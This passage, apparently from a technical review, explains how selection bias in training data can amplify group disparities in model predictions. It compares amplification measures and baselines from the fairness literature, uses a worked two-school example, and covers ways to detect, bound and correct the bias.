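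Kallus and Zhou used the same kind of police records as Rambachan and Roth but concluded that prejudice in the data carries over to the model. Both conclusions can hold because they rest on different assumptions. Kallus and Zhou mostly assume that selection depends only on recorded features, in which case no hidden risk inflates the estimates and reversal can't occur. The harm they describe comes from the developer's later correction, which Rambachan and Roth's model doesn't include. A lender that relied partly on interviews and then equalised approval rates in its own records could face both effects. The interviews would make the group held to the higher bar look safer than it is, and the correction could set that group's cut-off too high.

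## What baseline amplification should be measured against

The three views disagree partly because they compare different things. Amplification means that a disparity after sampling or training exceeds a baseline, so two researchers can correctly analyze the same model and still disagree about whether it amplified anything if they measure different disparities or use different baselines.

### The two schools on each measure

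In the earlier example, the office is 1.3 times as likely to sample failing pupils as passing pupils at both schools. The table compares the complete records with the selected ones for that example. The last two rows come from testing each model on all 2,000 pupils.

| Measure | Complete records | Selected records | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome gap in the records (points) | 5.0 | 5.1 | How far apart are the schools in the data? |
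| Odds ratio in the records | 1.23 | 1.23 | Did selection by outcome differ between the schools? |
| Gap in predicted pass rates (points) | 0 | 100 | How differently does the model treat the schools? |
| Accuracy gap (points) | 5 | 15 | How much more often is the model wrong about School B? |

The first two measures barely changed, but a pupil at School B who needs a predicted pass to get onto a course no longer has any chance of a place.

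Each measure also needs a baseline, and there are at least four candidates:

| Baseline | Comparison for the model trained on selected records | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes in the target population | Prediction gap of 100 against outcome gap of 5 | 95 points |
| Outcomes in the training sample | Prediction gap of 100 against outcome gap of 5.1 | 94.9 points |
| A model trained on a representative sample | Prediction gap of 100 against 0 | 100 points |
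| | Accuracy gap of 15 against 5 | 10 points |
| Separate models for each school | Accuracy gap of 15 against 15 | None |

Amplification should be measured against the target population to find out whether predictions differ between groups more than real outcomes do, and against the training sample to find out whether the model exaggerates the data it learned from. The two baselines give nearly the same result here only because selection was the same at both schools. If the office discards passing files only at School B, the outcome gap in the sample rises to 11.5 points. The predictions stay the same, but amplification over the training sample falls to 88.5 points because the baseline now includes some of the distortion caused by selection.

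An accuracy gap has to be compared with the gap in another model. Neither of these baselines works, because recorded outcomes have no accuracy of their own. Comparison with a model trained on a representative sample isolates the effect of sampling, and Zhioua and colleagues' definitions of sampling bias rely on a comparison of this kind. In practice, though, a developer who had a representative sample would normally just train on it.

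The ratio that Subramonian and colleagues use treats separate models, one trained on each group, as the measure of "the bias in the data alone", so it captures only the additional bias that comes from training on the groups together. Separate models trained on each school's selected files would predict "pass" at School A and "fail" at School B, as the shared model does, so the ratio is 1 even though selection has tripled the accuracy gap.

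Some definitions of amplification don't involve groups. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) defines it as predictions being more skewed towards one outcome than the actual outcomes are, which happens when the features are less informative about a case than the overall rate is. The model trained on complete records fits this definition well, because it predicts a pass for 100% of pupils when 57.5% pass. Selection almost removes amplification by this definition, since the model trained on selected records predicts a pass for 50%, close to the 51% in its training sample.

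### Comparing predictions with the training data

Much of the later work builds on *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017), which studied gender in image recognition. One of its data sets, imSitu, labels photographs with an activity and the people or things taking part in it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking photographs used for training, but in 16% of the trained model's cooking predictions for new photographs.

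Their bias score for an output *o* (such as cooking) and a group *g* (such as women) is the group's share of all the times the output appears:

*b*(*o*, *g*) = count of *o* with *g* / count of *o* with any group

If the score in the training data is above an equal share, which is one-half for two groups, they treat the output as linked to that group. They then subtract the training score from the score in the model's predictions:

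amplification = *b* in predictions − *b* in training data

For women and cooking, the amplification is 84 − 67, or 17 percentage points. The mean amplification across 212 activities in imSitu was 5.0 points, and about 46% of the activities showed amplification. Across 66 objects in COCO, a data set of photographs labelled with everyday objects, the mean was 3.6 points. Some changes were much larger. Men made up 40% of the people serving in the imSitu training photographs but 12% in the predictions.

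This measure doesn't require correct labels for the new photographs, so it takes little work to use. Without those labels, Zhao and colleagues have to assume that the new photographs come from the same distribution as the training set.

For the two schools, the output is "pass", and School A has 600 of the 1,150 passes, or 52.2%. Selecting records by outcome doesn't change this share, because the office samples passing files at the same rate from both schools. The model trained on the selected records predicts passes only at School A, so School A's share of predicted passes is 100%, an amplification of 47.8 points. When the model is trained on complete records, the share is 50% and the amplification is −2.2 points.

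### Giving the measure a direction

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found three faults in this measure and rebuilt it.

One fault of the measure is that it can link an output to the wrong group when the groups differ in size. In COCO, men appear in 56% of the photographs with ovens, which is more than half, so the measure links ovens to men. But men make up about 71% of the people in the data, so ovens should be linked to women. The model strengthened the link to women by predicting too few men with ovens, yet it scored −10 points, which the measure treats as a reduction in bias.

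The measure also counts only positive links. Suppose 40 of 50 people in one group have an outcome, and 10 of 50 in the other. A model that wrongly predicts "no" for the 10 people in the second group who have the outcome scores 20 points. A model that wrongly predicts "yes" for the 10 people in the first group who lack it scores 3.3 points, although it makes the same number of mistakes and they reinforce the same pattern.

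The measure's remaining fault is that it mixes up two kinds of error. Men's share of the photographs with keyboards rose from 70% in the training data to 83% in the predictions. The model could have been predicting keyboards too often in photographs of men, or men too often in photographs with keyboards. Wang and Russakovsky checked each separately. The model predicted keyboards too rarely in photographs of men, but it predicted men too often in photographs with keyboards (78% against 70%). The error was therefore in how it recognised gender, and improving its recognition of objects would not have addressed it.

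Their replacement starts from each group's rate of the outcome:

change = P(predicted outcome | group) − P(outcome | group)

If the outcome is less common in a group than overall, the measure reverses the sign of the change, so a fall counts as amplification. It then averages these signed changes over all groups and outcomes. A second formula covers the opposite direction, from outcome to group, by comparing P(predicted group | outcome) with P(group | outcome).

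With two groups and one outcome, the first formula gives half the growth in the gap between them. For the schools, that is (100 − 5)/2 = 47.5 points after selection and −2.5 points with complete records. Wang and colleagues used the same difference, without halving it, for English learners' test answers.

Separating the directions can change the conclusion. Wang and Russakovsky trained models on COCO photographs in which they hid progressively more of each person. On the new measures, the influence of gender on the predicted objects fell from 0.001 to −0.005, because the model could see less of the person, while the influence of objects on predicted gender rose from 0.027 to 0.049, because the objects were the main clue left. The 2017 measure, which doesn't separate the directions, rose from 0.010 to 0.019, which would suggest that hiding people made the bias worse.

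They also found that much of the original result for COCO depended on the gender predictor's cut-off. The predictor labelled 75.6% of the photographs as showing men, but only 71.2% did. When they moved the cut-off so that the proportions matched, the amplification that Zhao and colleagues had measured fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' own correction reduced it only to 0.021.

### Whose rates to compare with

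A photograph either contains an oven or does not, so its label is a reasonable baseline. Many tasks have no such truth. Wang and Russakovsky asked a language model to fill in the missing pronoun in sentences about people's occupations, and scored the same answers against four sets of expected rates:

| Expected pronouns for each occupation | Amplification |
|---|---|
| "He" and "she" equally often | 0.137 |
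| "He", "she" and "they" equally often | 0.091 |
| As in English Wikipedia | 0.037 |
| As in US employment figures for 2016 | −0.125 |

The model therefore amplifies gender bias relative to equality and reduces it relative to the 2016 workforce. Of the four baselines, Wikipedia is the closest to a training-sample baseline because it was part of the model's training data. The right baseline depends on the use. Someone checking a translation tool might want equal treatment, while a labour economist might want the employment figures.

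A low score can also hide a serious disparity. For COMPAS, the US system for predicting reoffending, Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification at nearly any cut-off, but a large difference between two racial groups in false-positive rates at every realistic one. A perfectly accurate model always has an amplification of zero, so the measure takes the recorded outcomes as the ideal. If the arrests behind those records reflect prejudice, matching them is a poor goal. (In the example of the harsh marker at School B, a model could reproduce the unfair marks exactly and score zero.)

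*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reaches a different result using COMPAS data. It uses the disparate impact ratio, which divides one group's rate of a result by the other's, so equal rates give 100%. The ratio was 48% in the training data and 37% in the predictions of a logistic regression trained on that data. This doesn't contradict Wang and Russakovsky's result, because they scored the existing system's predictions and used differences between rates. The paper describes the change as a 20.6% increase in disparity and as a 28.5% increase in Black people's relative likelihood of a high-risk label. The smaller figure is roughly the growth in the ratio's distance from 100%, from 52 points to 63.

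### What the cut-off adds

*Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) begins with a case very similar to the two schools. A company has hired 49% of female applicants and 51% of male applicants, and a model learns these rates. The model recommends anyone whose probability of being hired is at least one-half, so it recommends every man and no women, which widens the gap from 2 percentage points to 100.

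They divide the 100 points into 2 that come from past outcomes and 98 that come from applying the cut-off. Their tool is the margin complement, the amount by which the cut-off moves a person's score:

margin complement = prediction (0 or 1) − score

The model's prediction minus the past rate of positive decisions is 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 for men and 0 − 0.49 = −0.49 for women. The difference between these values is the 98 percentage points of amplification. The accuracy gap is zero, because the model agrees with the past decision for 51% of men and 51% of women, so even large amplification in predictions does not guarantee a gap in accuracy.

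The same division for the two schools is:

| Records used for training | Gap in scores | Added by the cut-off | Gap in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 5.0 | −5.0 | 0 |
| Selected | 5.1 | 94.9 | 100 |

With complete records, the cut-off removes the disparity in predictions, which Plecko and Bareinboim call amelioration. With selected records, the same cut-off of one-half adds almost all of the disparity, because selection has lowered School B's score from 55% to 48.5%. Yet in this division, selection appears to account for only 0.1 of a point, the change in the score gap. The division therefore shows at which step the disparity in predictions appears, but finding out why still requires a comparison with the model trained on complete records.

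For some uses, a possible remedy is to give the college the scores themselves. It would see 53.6% for one school and 48.5% for the other, a difference of about 5 points, though both scores would be more than 6 points too low.

Amplification can also arise before a cut-off is applied. *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization* (2020) found it in a model's predicted probabilities and left the cause as an open question. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) found that its strength varied with the model's accuracy, size and overconfidence and with the amount of training data. Amplification occurred mainly when group membership was easier to recognise than the outcome. The two schools are an extreme example, since the model's only input is each pupil's school.

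Plecko and Bareinboim also divide both parts of the gap by causal route. Race, for example, might affect a prediction directly, through something it influences (such as education), or through a background factor linked to both race and the prediction. The route matters in US discrimination law, where an employer can sometimes justify using a feature that differs between groups by showing that the business needs it. They propose two versions of that defence. Under weak business necessity, predictions may differ between groups by as much as real outcomes do, but the cut-off may not add to the difference. Strong business necessity places no limit on how much the cut-off adds. If the school were an acceptable feature, the weak version would allow the 5-point difference and forbid the other 95 points.

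In the COMPAS data, race had no significant estimated direct effect on reoffending, but it did have one on the commercial system's predictions. The cut-off added to the disparity by all three routes. These estimates depend on the causal diagram being right, and in particular on the absence of unrecorded common causes. A court that adopted the distinction would have to settle arguments about the diagram before arguments about the cut-off.

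### Comparing like with like

A baseline can also mislead because it describes different cases from the predictions. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested this with Stable Diffusion, a model that draws pictures from written prompts, and the public collection of captioned images that it learned from. They chose 62 occupations, generated 500 images for each occupation with each of four prompts, and used software to classify the gender of the person shown. Their measure is how much further the share of women is from 50% in the generated images (*G*) than in the training images (*T*):

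amplification = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

In the paper's example, 25% of the engineers in the training images are women, but only 10% of the generated engineers are. The distance from an even 50% split grows from 25 points to 40, so the amplification is 15 points.

However, the prompts didn't mention gender (for example, "a photo of the face of an engineer"), while about 60% of the training captions did. Captions were also more likely to mention gender when it was unusual for the job, specifying it for 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones. Among engineers whose captions left gender out, only 10% were women, the same share as in the generated images, so there is no amplification when those captions are the baseline.

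Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison for all the occupations, making the captions and prompts more alike each time:

| Training captions used as the baseline | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any that name the occupation | 12.6 |
| Those with no explicit mention of gender | 8.7 |
| Those most similar in wording to the prompts | 6.8 |
| Similar wording and no mention of gender | 4.4 |
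| Any, with the captions themselves as prompts | 0.7 |

About two-thirds of the apparent amplification had disappeared by the fourth row, but the unexplained remainder was statistically significant for two of the four prompts. The last figure is less impressive than it looks, because many of the prompts behind it stated the person's gender and the model almost always followed the instruction. For captions that didn't mention gender, the figure was 2.1 points.

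The result changes the explanation, but someone who asks for a picture of an engineer still gets a woman one time in ten. The matched captions are the better baseline for judging whether the model learned its training data faithfully. Seshadri and colleagues treat whether the pictures are more lopsided than the profession as a separate question, and the baseline for that should be real engineers.

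### Recent revisions

Several later measures try to fix shortcomings in earlier ones. *Men Also Do Laundry* (2022) extends the earlier measures to combinations of attributes, such as several objects in one photograph. It also reports much higher values when it uses the absolute size of each change than when increases and decreases can cancel out. Using absolute values keeps a model that exaggerates some links and weakens others from looking harmless, but it also counts weakened links as amplification.

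Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, object that measures based on counting how often labels occur together can miss bias in balanced data. Suppose half the cooks in a set of photographs are women, but the women usually wear hairnets and the men don't. If nobody has labelled the hairnets, the data look unbiased, and a model that learns to associate hairnets with women can still get a score of zero. Tokas and colleagues instead train a second model to guess the outcome from the group. They compare how well it guesses the first model's predictions (*M*) with how well it guesses the true labels (*D*):

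amplification = (*M* − *D*) / (*M* + *D*)

One argument is that introducing bias into unbiased data is worse than adding the same amount to data that are already biased. On a measure that reflects this, a rise in bias from 0 to 0.05 scores 1, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 scores about 0.03. But any rise from zero gets the maximum score of 1, however small it is.

How the guesses are scored also matters. Scoring them by the second model's accuracy, one of the options that Tokas and colleagues mention, works badly for the two schools. Even with their adjustment for the first model's errors, amplification is about 0.32 for the model trained on complete records, which treats the schools identically, and 0.33 for the one that separates them completely. When every pupil gets the same prediction, the second model can easily guess it without knowing the school.

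In 2025, Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi, in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, criticised the practice of comparing test predictions with training data at all. If the two sets differ, the result mixes the model's own bias with the difference between the sets. Their Scaled Bias Amplification compares predictions with the true labels of the same test cases. They tried it on images of digits whose colours were strongly linked to the digit in training:

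| Model, with the strongest colour link | Accuracy with the link removed | Multi-attribute measure | Scaled Bias Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 25.5% | 14.5 | 1.07 |
| Training designed to ignore colour | 74.6% | 26.7 | 0.32 |

The better model scores as more biased on the older measure. This is probably because a model that ignores colour makes predictions unlike its training data, and an absolute difference counts that as amplification.

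The new measure also uses absolute differences, so it doesn't show whether a model widens or narrows a disparity. Dwivedi and colleagues want to stop noisy estimates for rare attributes from dominating the score, but their formula divides each difference by the square root of the number of cases, which gives an attribute with 100 test images ten times the weight of one with 10,000. For image captions, *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) offers a directional measure, after earlier work showed that scores on an existing one could change with the software used to represent sentences as numbers.

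The test set must also resemble the target population to serve as the baseline, and records held out from the files the office selected do not resemble it.

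## Whether amplification can be detected and traced to sampling

The commonest way to miss amplification is to test a model on records that went through the same selection as its training data. *Whence Is A Model Fair?* (2025) warns that this is likely when developers split one archive at random. With the earlier selection factor of 1.3 at both schools, the model predicts "pass" at School A and "fail" at School B, and the two possible tests disagree:

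| Test set | Accuracy, School A | Accuracy, School B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back files from the selected archive | 53.6% | 51.5% | 2 |
| All 2,000 pupils | 60% | 45% | 15 |

The selected files understate accuracy at School A by about 6 points and overstate it at School B by about as much. Neither a larger test set from the same archive nor a new split would correct these errors.

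### A controlled comparison

To find out what selection does to the gap, a developer has to vary the selection and hold everything else fixed:

1. Set aside a test set that represents the target population, with a known outcome for everyone in it.
2. From the remaining records, draw one training sample at random and another of the same size with the selection under study. Keep each group's number of records the same in both.
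3. Train the same algorithm on each sample, measure both accuracy gaps on the fixed test set and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat with fresh samples and report the average change with an interval.

If the sizes differed, the comparison would mix the effect of selection with the effect of having less data. Repeating the comparison matters because a single pair of samples can mislead. Suppose the schools have many years of records with constant pass rates, and each training sample contains 1,001 files per school. Random samples almost always give a gap of 5 points. Samples with a selection factor of 1.3 give a gap of 15 points about 83% of the time, a gap of 5 points about 16% of the time and a reversed gap in the rest. A developer who ran the comparison once would therefore have about a one-in-six chance of finding no effect. The average change is 8.1 points, and 100 pairs of samples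 would put a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 9 points around it.

That interval covers only the variation between training samples. The test set is also a sample, and drawing more training samples doesn't make it larger. With 1,000 School B pupils in the test set, the 10-point fall in accuracy for that school has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, and with 100 pupils the margin is nearly 20. The developer should therefore resample the test pupils as well.

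*DCAST* (2024), a paper on training with selected data, describes representative test data as rarely available. As a substitute, it recommends adding selection to the training set and testing on the original records. This test shows the effect of the added selection, but if the original records were already selected, it can't show the effect of that earlier selection.

### Searching for the affected subgroup

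The comparison also requires the developer to name the groups in advance. Ravishankar and colleagues consider an auditor who doesn't know which subgroup to look at. They introduce selection into one subgroup's training records, leave the test records unchanged, and measure how strong the selection must be before the auditor can find it from the predictions and test outcomes. The auditor uses Bias Scan, a search method from Zhang and Neill's *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers* (2016).

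Bias Scan compares two explanations of the test outcomes. Under one, the model's predicted odds are right for everyone. Under the other, the true odds in some subgroup are *q* times the predicted odds. When the auditor is looking for overestimates, *q* is below 1. The subgroup's score is the logarithm of how much better the second explanation fits:

score = sum over the subgroup of [*y* log *q* − log(1 − *p* + *qp*)]

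Here *p* is a person's predicted probability, *y* is 1 if the person had the outcome and 0 otherwise, and the scan uses the *q* that gives the highest score.

With failing as the outcome, the model trained on selected files gives every School B pupil a 51.5% chance of failing, but 45% fail. The best *q* is 0.77, or 1/1.3, which exactly undoes the selection. For 1,000 pupils the score is 8.6, so the outcomes are about 5,000 times as likely under the second explanation.

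A high score alone isn't conclusive, because the scan searches so many subgroups that the best of them will score well by luck. A subgroup can be any choice of one or more values for each feature, such as women in either of two age bands. Four features with five values each allow more than 900,000 subgroups, and a fifth raises the number to nearly 29 million. The scan can't try them all. It starts from a random subgroup, finds the best set of values for one feature while holding the others fixed, then moves to the next feature, and stops when the score no longer rises. It restarts many times because it can get stuck on a subgroup that scores well but isn't the best. The search is fast because the values of a single feature can be put in an order that rules out most of their combinations.

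Ravishankar and colleagues derive a limit on how high the best score is likely to be when the model is right:

threshold = 0.202*M* + 0.523*z*√*M*

*M* is the number of distinct combinations of features (covariate profiles) in the test data, and *z* depends on the acceptable rate of false alarms. For 100 profiles and a 5% rate, *z* is 1.645 and the threshold is 20.2 + 8.6, or 28.8. The constants come from limits on how much a single profile adds to the best score when nothing is wrong, which is at most 0.202 on average, with a standard deviation of at most 0.523. The derivation counts every profile that would raise the score, even if the scan could not combine them into one subgroup, so the threshold is stricter than it needs to be.

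Suppose School B's pupils all have a 45% chance of failing and the test data contain 100 profiles. The number of School B pupils needed for an expected score of 28.8 falls steeply as selection gets stronger:

| Selection factor at School B | School B pupils needed in the test set |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 25,500 |
| 1.3 | 3,400 |
| 1.6 | 1,050 |
| 2.0 | 480 |

Bias Scan detects distorted probabilities, and whether they affect accuracy depends on where the cut-off lies. With 1,000 pupils from School B, the scan would probably miss the factor of 1.3 that tripled the accuracy gap. But with 30,000, it would probably flag a factor of 1.1, which changes no predictions and leaves the gap at 5 points.

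The theory rests on four assumptions. The first is that the model learns the probabilities in its training data exactly, given enough records. The second is that every combination of features in the target population also occurs in training. The third is that no combination makes the outcome certain or impossible. The fourth is that the number of profiles is more than about 30 and stays fixed as the test set grows. Under these conditions, the subgroup's score rises in proportion to the number of test records while the threshold does not change, so a large enough test set will reveal any selection factor above 1.

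All of this also assumes that the selection has not affected the test outcomes. In files held back from the selected archive for testing, 51.5% of School B's pupils fail, as the model predicts, so the scan detects nothing.

### Trials on court and police records

Ravishankar and colleagues first tried this on the COMPAS records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They trained models to predict a new arrest within two years from gender, race, type of charge, number of earlier offences and whether the defendant was under 25. In the training data they oversampled women with a new arrest, by factors from 1 to 10, so that the models would overestimate women's risk. In separate runs they oversampled only white women with a new arrest. They ran 100 trials for each setting, using 80% of the records for training and an unaltered 20% for testing.

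When the selection affected all women, the scores closely followed the theory for both logistic regression and a random forest. Above the detectable factor, the subgroup the scan returned matched the women almost exactly. When the selection affected only white women, the overlap between the true and detected subgroups (the number of people in both, divided by the number in either) was still about 0.9 with the random forest.

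With logistic regression, the overlap for white women levelled off at about 0.4, however strong the selection. A standard logistic regression has one weight for being a woman and another for being white, but none specific to white women, so it spread the distortion over all women and all white people, including many whose records nobody had altered. Adding an interaction term, a feature that marks white women specifically, made the scores match the theory almost perfectly again. A low score can therefore mean that the model was too simple to learn the distortion caused by the selection, and a more flexible model later trained on the same records could learn it in full.

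Their other trial used data from real selection, the 760,489 stops that New York police made between 2008 and 2012 on suspicion of weapon possession. A preliminary model used the location and recorded circumstances of each stop to estimate the chance that it would turn up a weapon. If officers had made only the stops with an estimated chance of at least 10%, they would have made 4.8% of the stops and found 46% of the weapons. The share of people stopped who were neither Black nor Hispanic would have risen from 9% to 23%.

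Ravishankar and colleagues treated these high-probability stops as the less biased policy and used only them for testing. They trained a random forest to predict from borough, sex and age whether a stopped person was Black, gradually adding the low-probability stops to the training data. With all of them included, the odds that a stopped person was Black were 2.675 times as high in the affected subgroup. Whenever the training data contained any low-probability stops, the scan returned the same subgroup, people under 70 in every borough except the Bronx. Its score was consistently about 16% below the theoretical one, probably because the real selection factor varied within the subgroup.

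This is weaker evidence than the COMPAS trial. Nobody knew the true subgroup, so the researchers treated the one the scan found as correct and calculated the selection factor from it. The comparison policy also still reflects where officers chose to patrol. And because the outcome was race, the study measures a distortion in who gets stopped, not an accuracy gap between groups.

Even a clear alarm leaves the cause open. Zhang and Neill designed Bias Scan to find places where a model is too inflexible, with no selection involved. They ran it on 6,172 COMPAS records, using a model based on the commercial risk scores, and found no significant bias by race. But defendants with more than five earlier offences had a predicted reoffending rate of 60% and an actual rate of 72%, while those with none had a predicted rate of 38% and an actual rate of 29%. Outcome-dependent selection could produce the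 same pattern. (In several data sets they also held back half of the records to check the subgroups they had found. The bias there pointed the same way but was smaller, as one would expect after a search for the highest score.)

The same ambiguity affects simple comparisons of accuracy. *Inside the Black Box* (Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues, 2024) found that models predicting college success were less accurate for Black and Hispanic students. It lists three possible reasons: more errors in those students' data, missing features that matter more for them, and too few successful Black and Hispanic students in the training records. Only the last concerns sampling. Ravishankar and colleagues knew the cause in their COMPAS trial because they had introduced it themselves. In practice, identifying the cause requires a controlled comparison.

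### Gaps that appear by chance

A test set can represent the population and still include too few people from one group to measure a gap reliably. In *Beyond “Biased or Not”*, Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026) simulated models that make mistakes at the same rate in two groups of students, so any measured gap was due to chance in sampling. In one setting, 10 of the 1,000 students were in the smaller group, 30% of outcomes were positive, and the models misclassified 10% of students. Over 100 runs, the middle 90% of the gaps in false-positive rates ranged from −11.5 to 18.8 percentage points. A study with one such sample could have reported a serious bias against either group.

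This range arises because a group of 10 with 30% positives has seven negatives, so its false-positive rate can only be 0%, 14%, 29% and so on. Subtracting the other group's rate of about 10% gives a gap of roughly −10, 4 or 19 points, so the gap can't be closer to zero than about 4 points.

Rare outcomes make the problem worse. *Bias or Insufficient Sample Size?* (Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi, 2025), an earlier version of the work, includes a setting where 5% of outcomes were positive. In that setting, the gap in false-negative rates for a group of 10 ranged from −12 to 90 points. A group that small usually has at most one positive, and if the model misses it, the false-negative rate is 100%. For false-positive rates, the range was about 30 points wide for a group of 10 and about 5 points for a group of 500.

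For the two schools, the 95% margin on the measured accuracy gap depends on the number of test pupils as follows:

| Test pupils per school | Margin on the gap (points) |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±31 |
| 100 | ±14 |
| 1,000 | ±4 |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 |

A test with 100 pupils per school could barely distinguish a 15-point accuracy gap from zero, and detecting a 5-point gap would require about 1,000 pupils per school. Real audits often have far fewer. The Ontario college model was right for 29 of 42 students of unknown gender (69%), with a 95% interval of about 54% to 81%.

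Choi and colleagues also trained a model on real records of 3,630 students to predict who would graduate. Its false-positive rate was 67.9% for women and 61.6% for men. The 6.3-point difference had a 95% interval of −2.8 to 15.3, so the data are compatible with both no difference and a large one. They prefer intervals like this to p-values because a non-significant p-value is easy to misread as evidence that a model treats groups alike, when often the group was just too small to show a difference.

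They also advise using large enough groups, checking at least two measures, and reporting how large a bias is instead of just whether it exists. They acknowledge that collecting more data on marginalised students can reduce those students' privacy. When more data aren't available, they suggest bootstrapping, which means resampling the existing records many times to see how much the result varies.

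The bootstrap works poorly for the smallest groups. If the model correctly classified all seven negatives in a group of 10, every resample would show a false-positive rate of 0% and the bootstrap interval would have zero width. For gaps in false-positive and false-negative rates, Choi and colleagues recommend a formula by Newcombe, which builds on an interval for each group's rate. Here, the interval for this group's false-positive rate would run from 0% to 35%, which better reflects the uncertainty of a sample of seven people.

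### Dividing a fall in accuracy into two parts

Suppose a model does worse in the target population than on its own held-back records, and both sets are large. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the drop into parts due to two changes. The target population may include more of the kinds of people for whom the model predicts less accurately, and people with the same features may have different outcomes in the two sets.

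An invented example shows the steps. A model predicts exam results for pupils with good and poor attendance:

| | Share of training records | Share of target population | Error on training records | Error in target population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good attendance | 80% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Poor attendance | 20% | 50% | 30% | 40% |

Overall error rises from 14% to 25%, or by 11 points. If the mix changes first and the link second, the mix accounts for 6 points and the link for 5. In the opposite order, the link accounts for 2 and the mix for 9. Cai and colleagues avoid having to choose an order by comparing the two links on a shared mix, which gives most weight to people who are common in both populations. They make each kind of person's weight proportional to *ab*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are its shares of the two populations. Here that gives 68% good and 32% poor attendance. The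 rise then has three steps:

- from the training mix to the shared mix, with the training link: 2.3 points
- from the training link to the target link, on the shared mix: 3.2 points
- from the shared mix to the target mix, with the target link: 5.5 points

The mix therefore accounts for 7.8 points and the link for 3.2. With many features, it is impossible to count each kind of person, so the method trains a second classifier to predict which population a record came from. The method gives the most weight to records that this classifier can't place confidently.

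Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data, with models that predict whether someone has a job. They arranged each problem themselves and so knew the right answer:

| Training records | Fall due to mix (points) | Fall due to link (points) |
|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, for use in Maryland, without education | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| Only people aged 25 or under, for use on everyone | 17.4 | 0.0 |
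| Too many people aged 25 or under, for use on everyone | 7.2 | 0.3 |

The standard error of the link estimate was about 1 point in the first and last rows and half a point in the middle one, so the method clearly identified the right kind of change each time. In the first row, accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. People in Maryland tend to have more education, but the model did not have this feature, so people with the same recorded features had different chances of having a job in the two states. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

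To apply the two-way division to an accuracy gap, a developer could run it separately for each group and subtract the results. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) takes a more general approach, starting from the same division and then searching for subgroups in which either change causes a large loss. The analyst must decide beforehand the minimum subgroup size and the minimum loss to consider.

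Neither method identifies sampling as the cause. At School B, accuracy falls from 51.5% on the selected files to 45% among all pupils, and because school is the only feature, the whole fall counts as a changed link. The result would be the same if the office had kept every file and the exam had since become easier, raising the pass rate from 48.5% to 55%. A missing feature can also produce a changed link, as in the West Virginia example. A changed mix is ambiguous too, because the archive may have lost certain people's files or the population may have changed. Both methods also need outcomes from the target population, and Cai and colleagues' division does not work if the two populations have no kinds of people in common.

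### What the missing people leave undetermined

Often nobody has those outcomes. What a test on the remaining records can establish then depends on how people came to be missing. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, work this out for an ideal model that uses every feature and group membership and has learned its training data perfectly:

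| What selection depends on | Scores match real chances in the target population | Equal scores mean equal chances in both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Features only, or group only | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome only | No | Yes |
| Outcome together with group or features | No | Not guaranteed |

The office that discards passing files at both schools belongs in the middle row, and the office that discards them only at School B belongs in the last. The files alone don't show which row applies. A sampled pass rate of 48.5% at School B could come from a true rate of 48.5% with no selection or from a true rate of 55% with a selection factor of 1.3.

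Knowing how many files are missing puts limits on the accuracy gap. Suppose the office kept every failing file but lost 138 passing files at School A and 127 at School B, and the developer knows these totals but not whether the lost files were passes or failures. The model's accuracy at School A would be 46.2% if every lost file was a failure and 60% if every one was a pass. At School B, where the model predicts "fail", the range is 45% to 57.7%. The accuracy gap could therefore range from 11.5 points in School B's favour to 15 points in School A's.

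If the developer is confident that passing files were at least as likely to go missing as failing ones, the possible gap narrows to between 2 and 15 points in School A's favour. The 2-point gap measured on the selected test set is the smallest in this range, and the true gap is at the top.

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) turn this kind of reasoning into a general procedure in *The Fragility of Fairness*. The analyst draws a diagram of how the data arose, sets a limit on how strong the selection could be, and adds any other assumptions. A computer then finds the smallest and largest values of a fairness measure consistent with these inputs. They judged that 85% of the benchmark data sets they reviewed, all tied to real decisions, had selection bias. In their experiments, realistic amounts of bias often made the range so wide that the original assessment was almost uninformative. Comparisons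 of how often each group gets a positive prediction were the most robust to bias, and comparisons of how often those positive predictions are correct were the least.

They also point out that a company with a long history of rejecting women may receive few applications from them. An audit of its applicants will then leave out women who didn't apply because they expected to be rejected. Someone has to decide whether those women belong to the population the audit is about, and counting lost files would not settle that.

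A single outside figure is sometimes enough to correct for selection. If the exam board publishes School B's true pass rate of 55%, the developer can divide the odds of failing in the files (1.06) by the true odds (0.82) to get the selection factor of 1.3. Counting each passing file 1.3 times then gives the correct accuracy of 45%. For a model with more features, one published rate per school would be enough only if selection was equally strong for every kind of pupil there. Otherwise the developer needs outcomes for some of the people left out. A lender, for example, can get these by approving a few loans at random.

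## Whether changing the sample removes the gap

The three views predict different results when a developer changes the sample. If selection multiplied the disparity, undoing the selection should return the gap to its original size, and collecting more records in the same way should have no effect. If scarcity caused the gap, more records from the smaller group should narrow it. If a poor sample was hiding a disparity, a better sample could widen the gap.

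### Undoing the selection

In the two-school example, a developer who knows that the selection factor is 1.3 can count each failing file as 1/1.3, or 0.77, of a file during training. This restores the original odds of passing at both schools. The model again predicts "pass" at both, and its accuracy at School B rises from 45% back to 55%.

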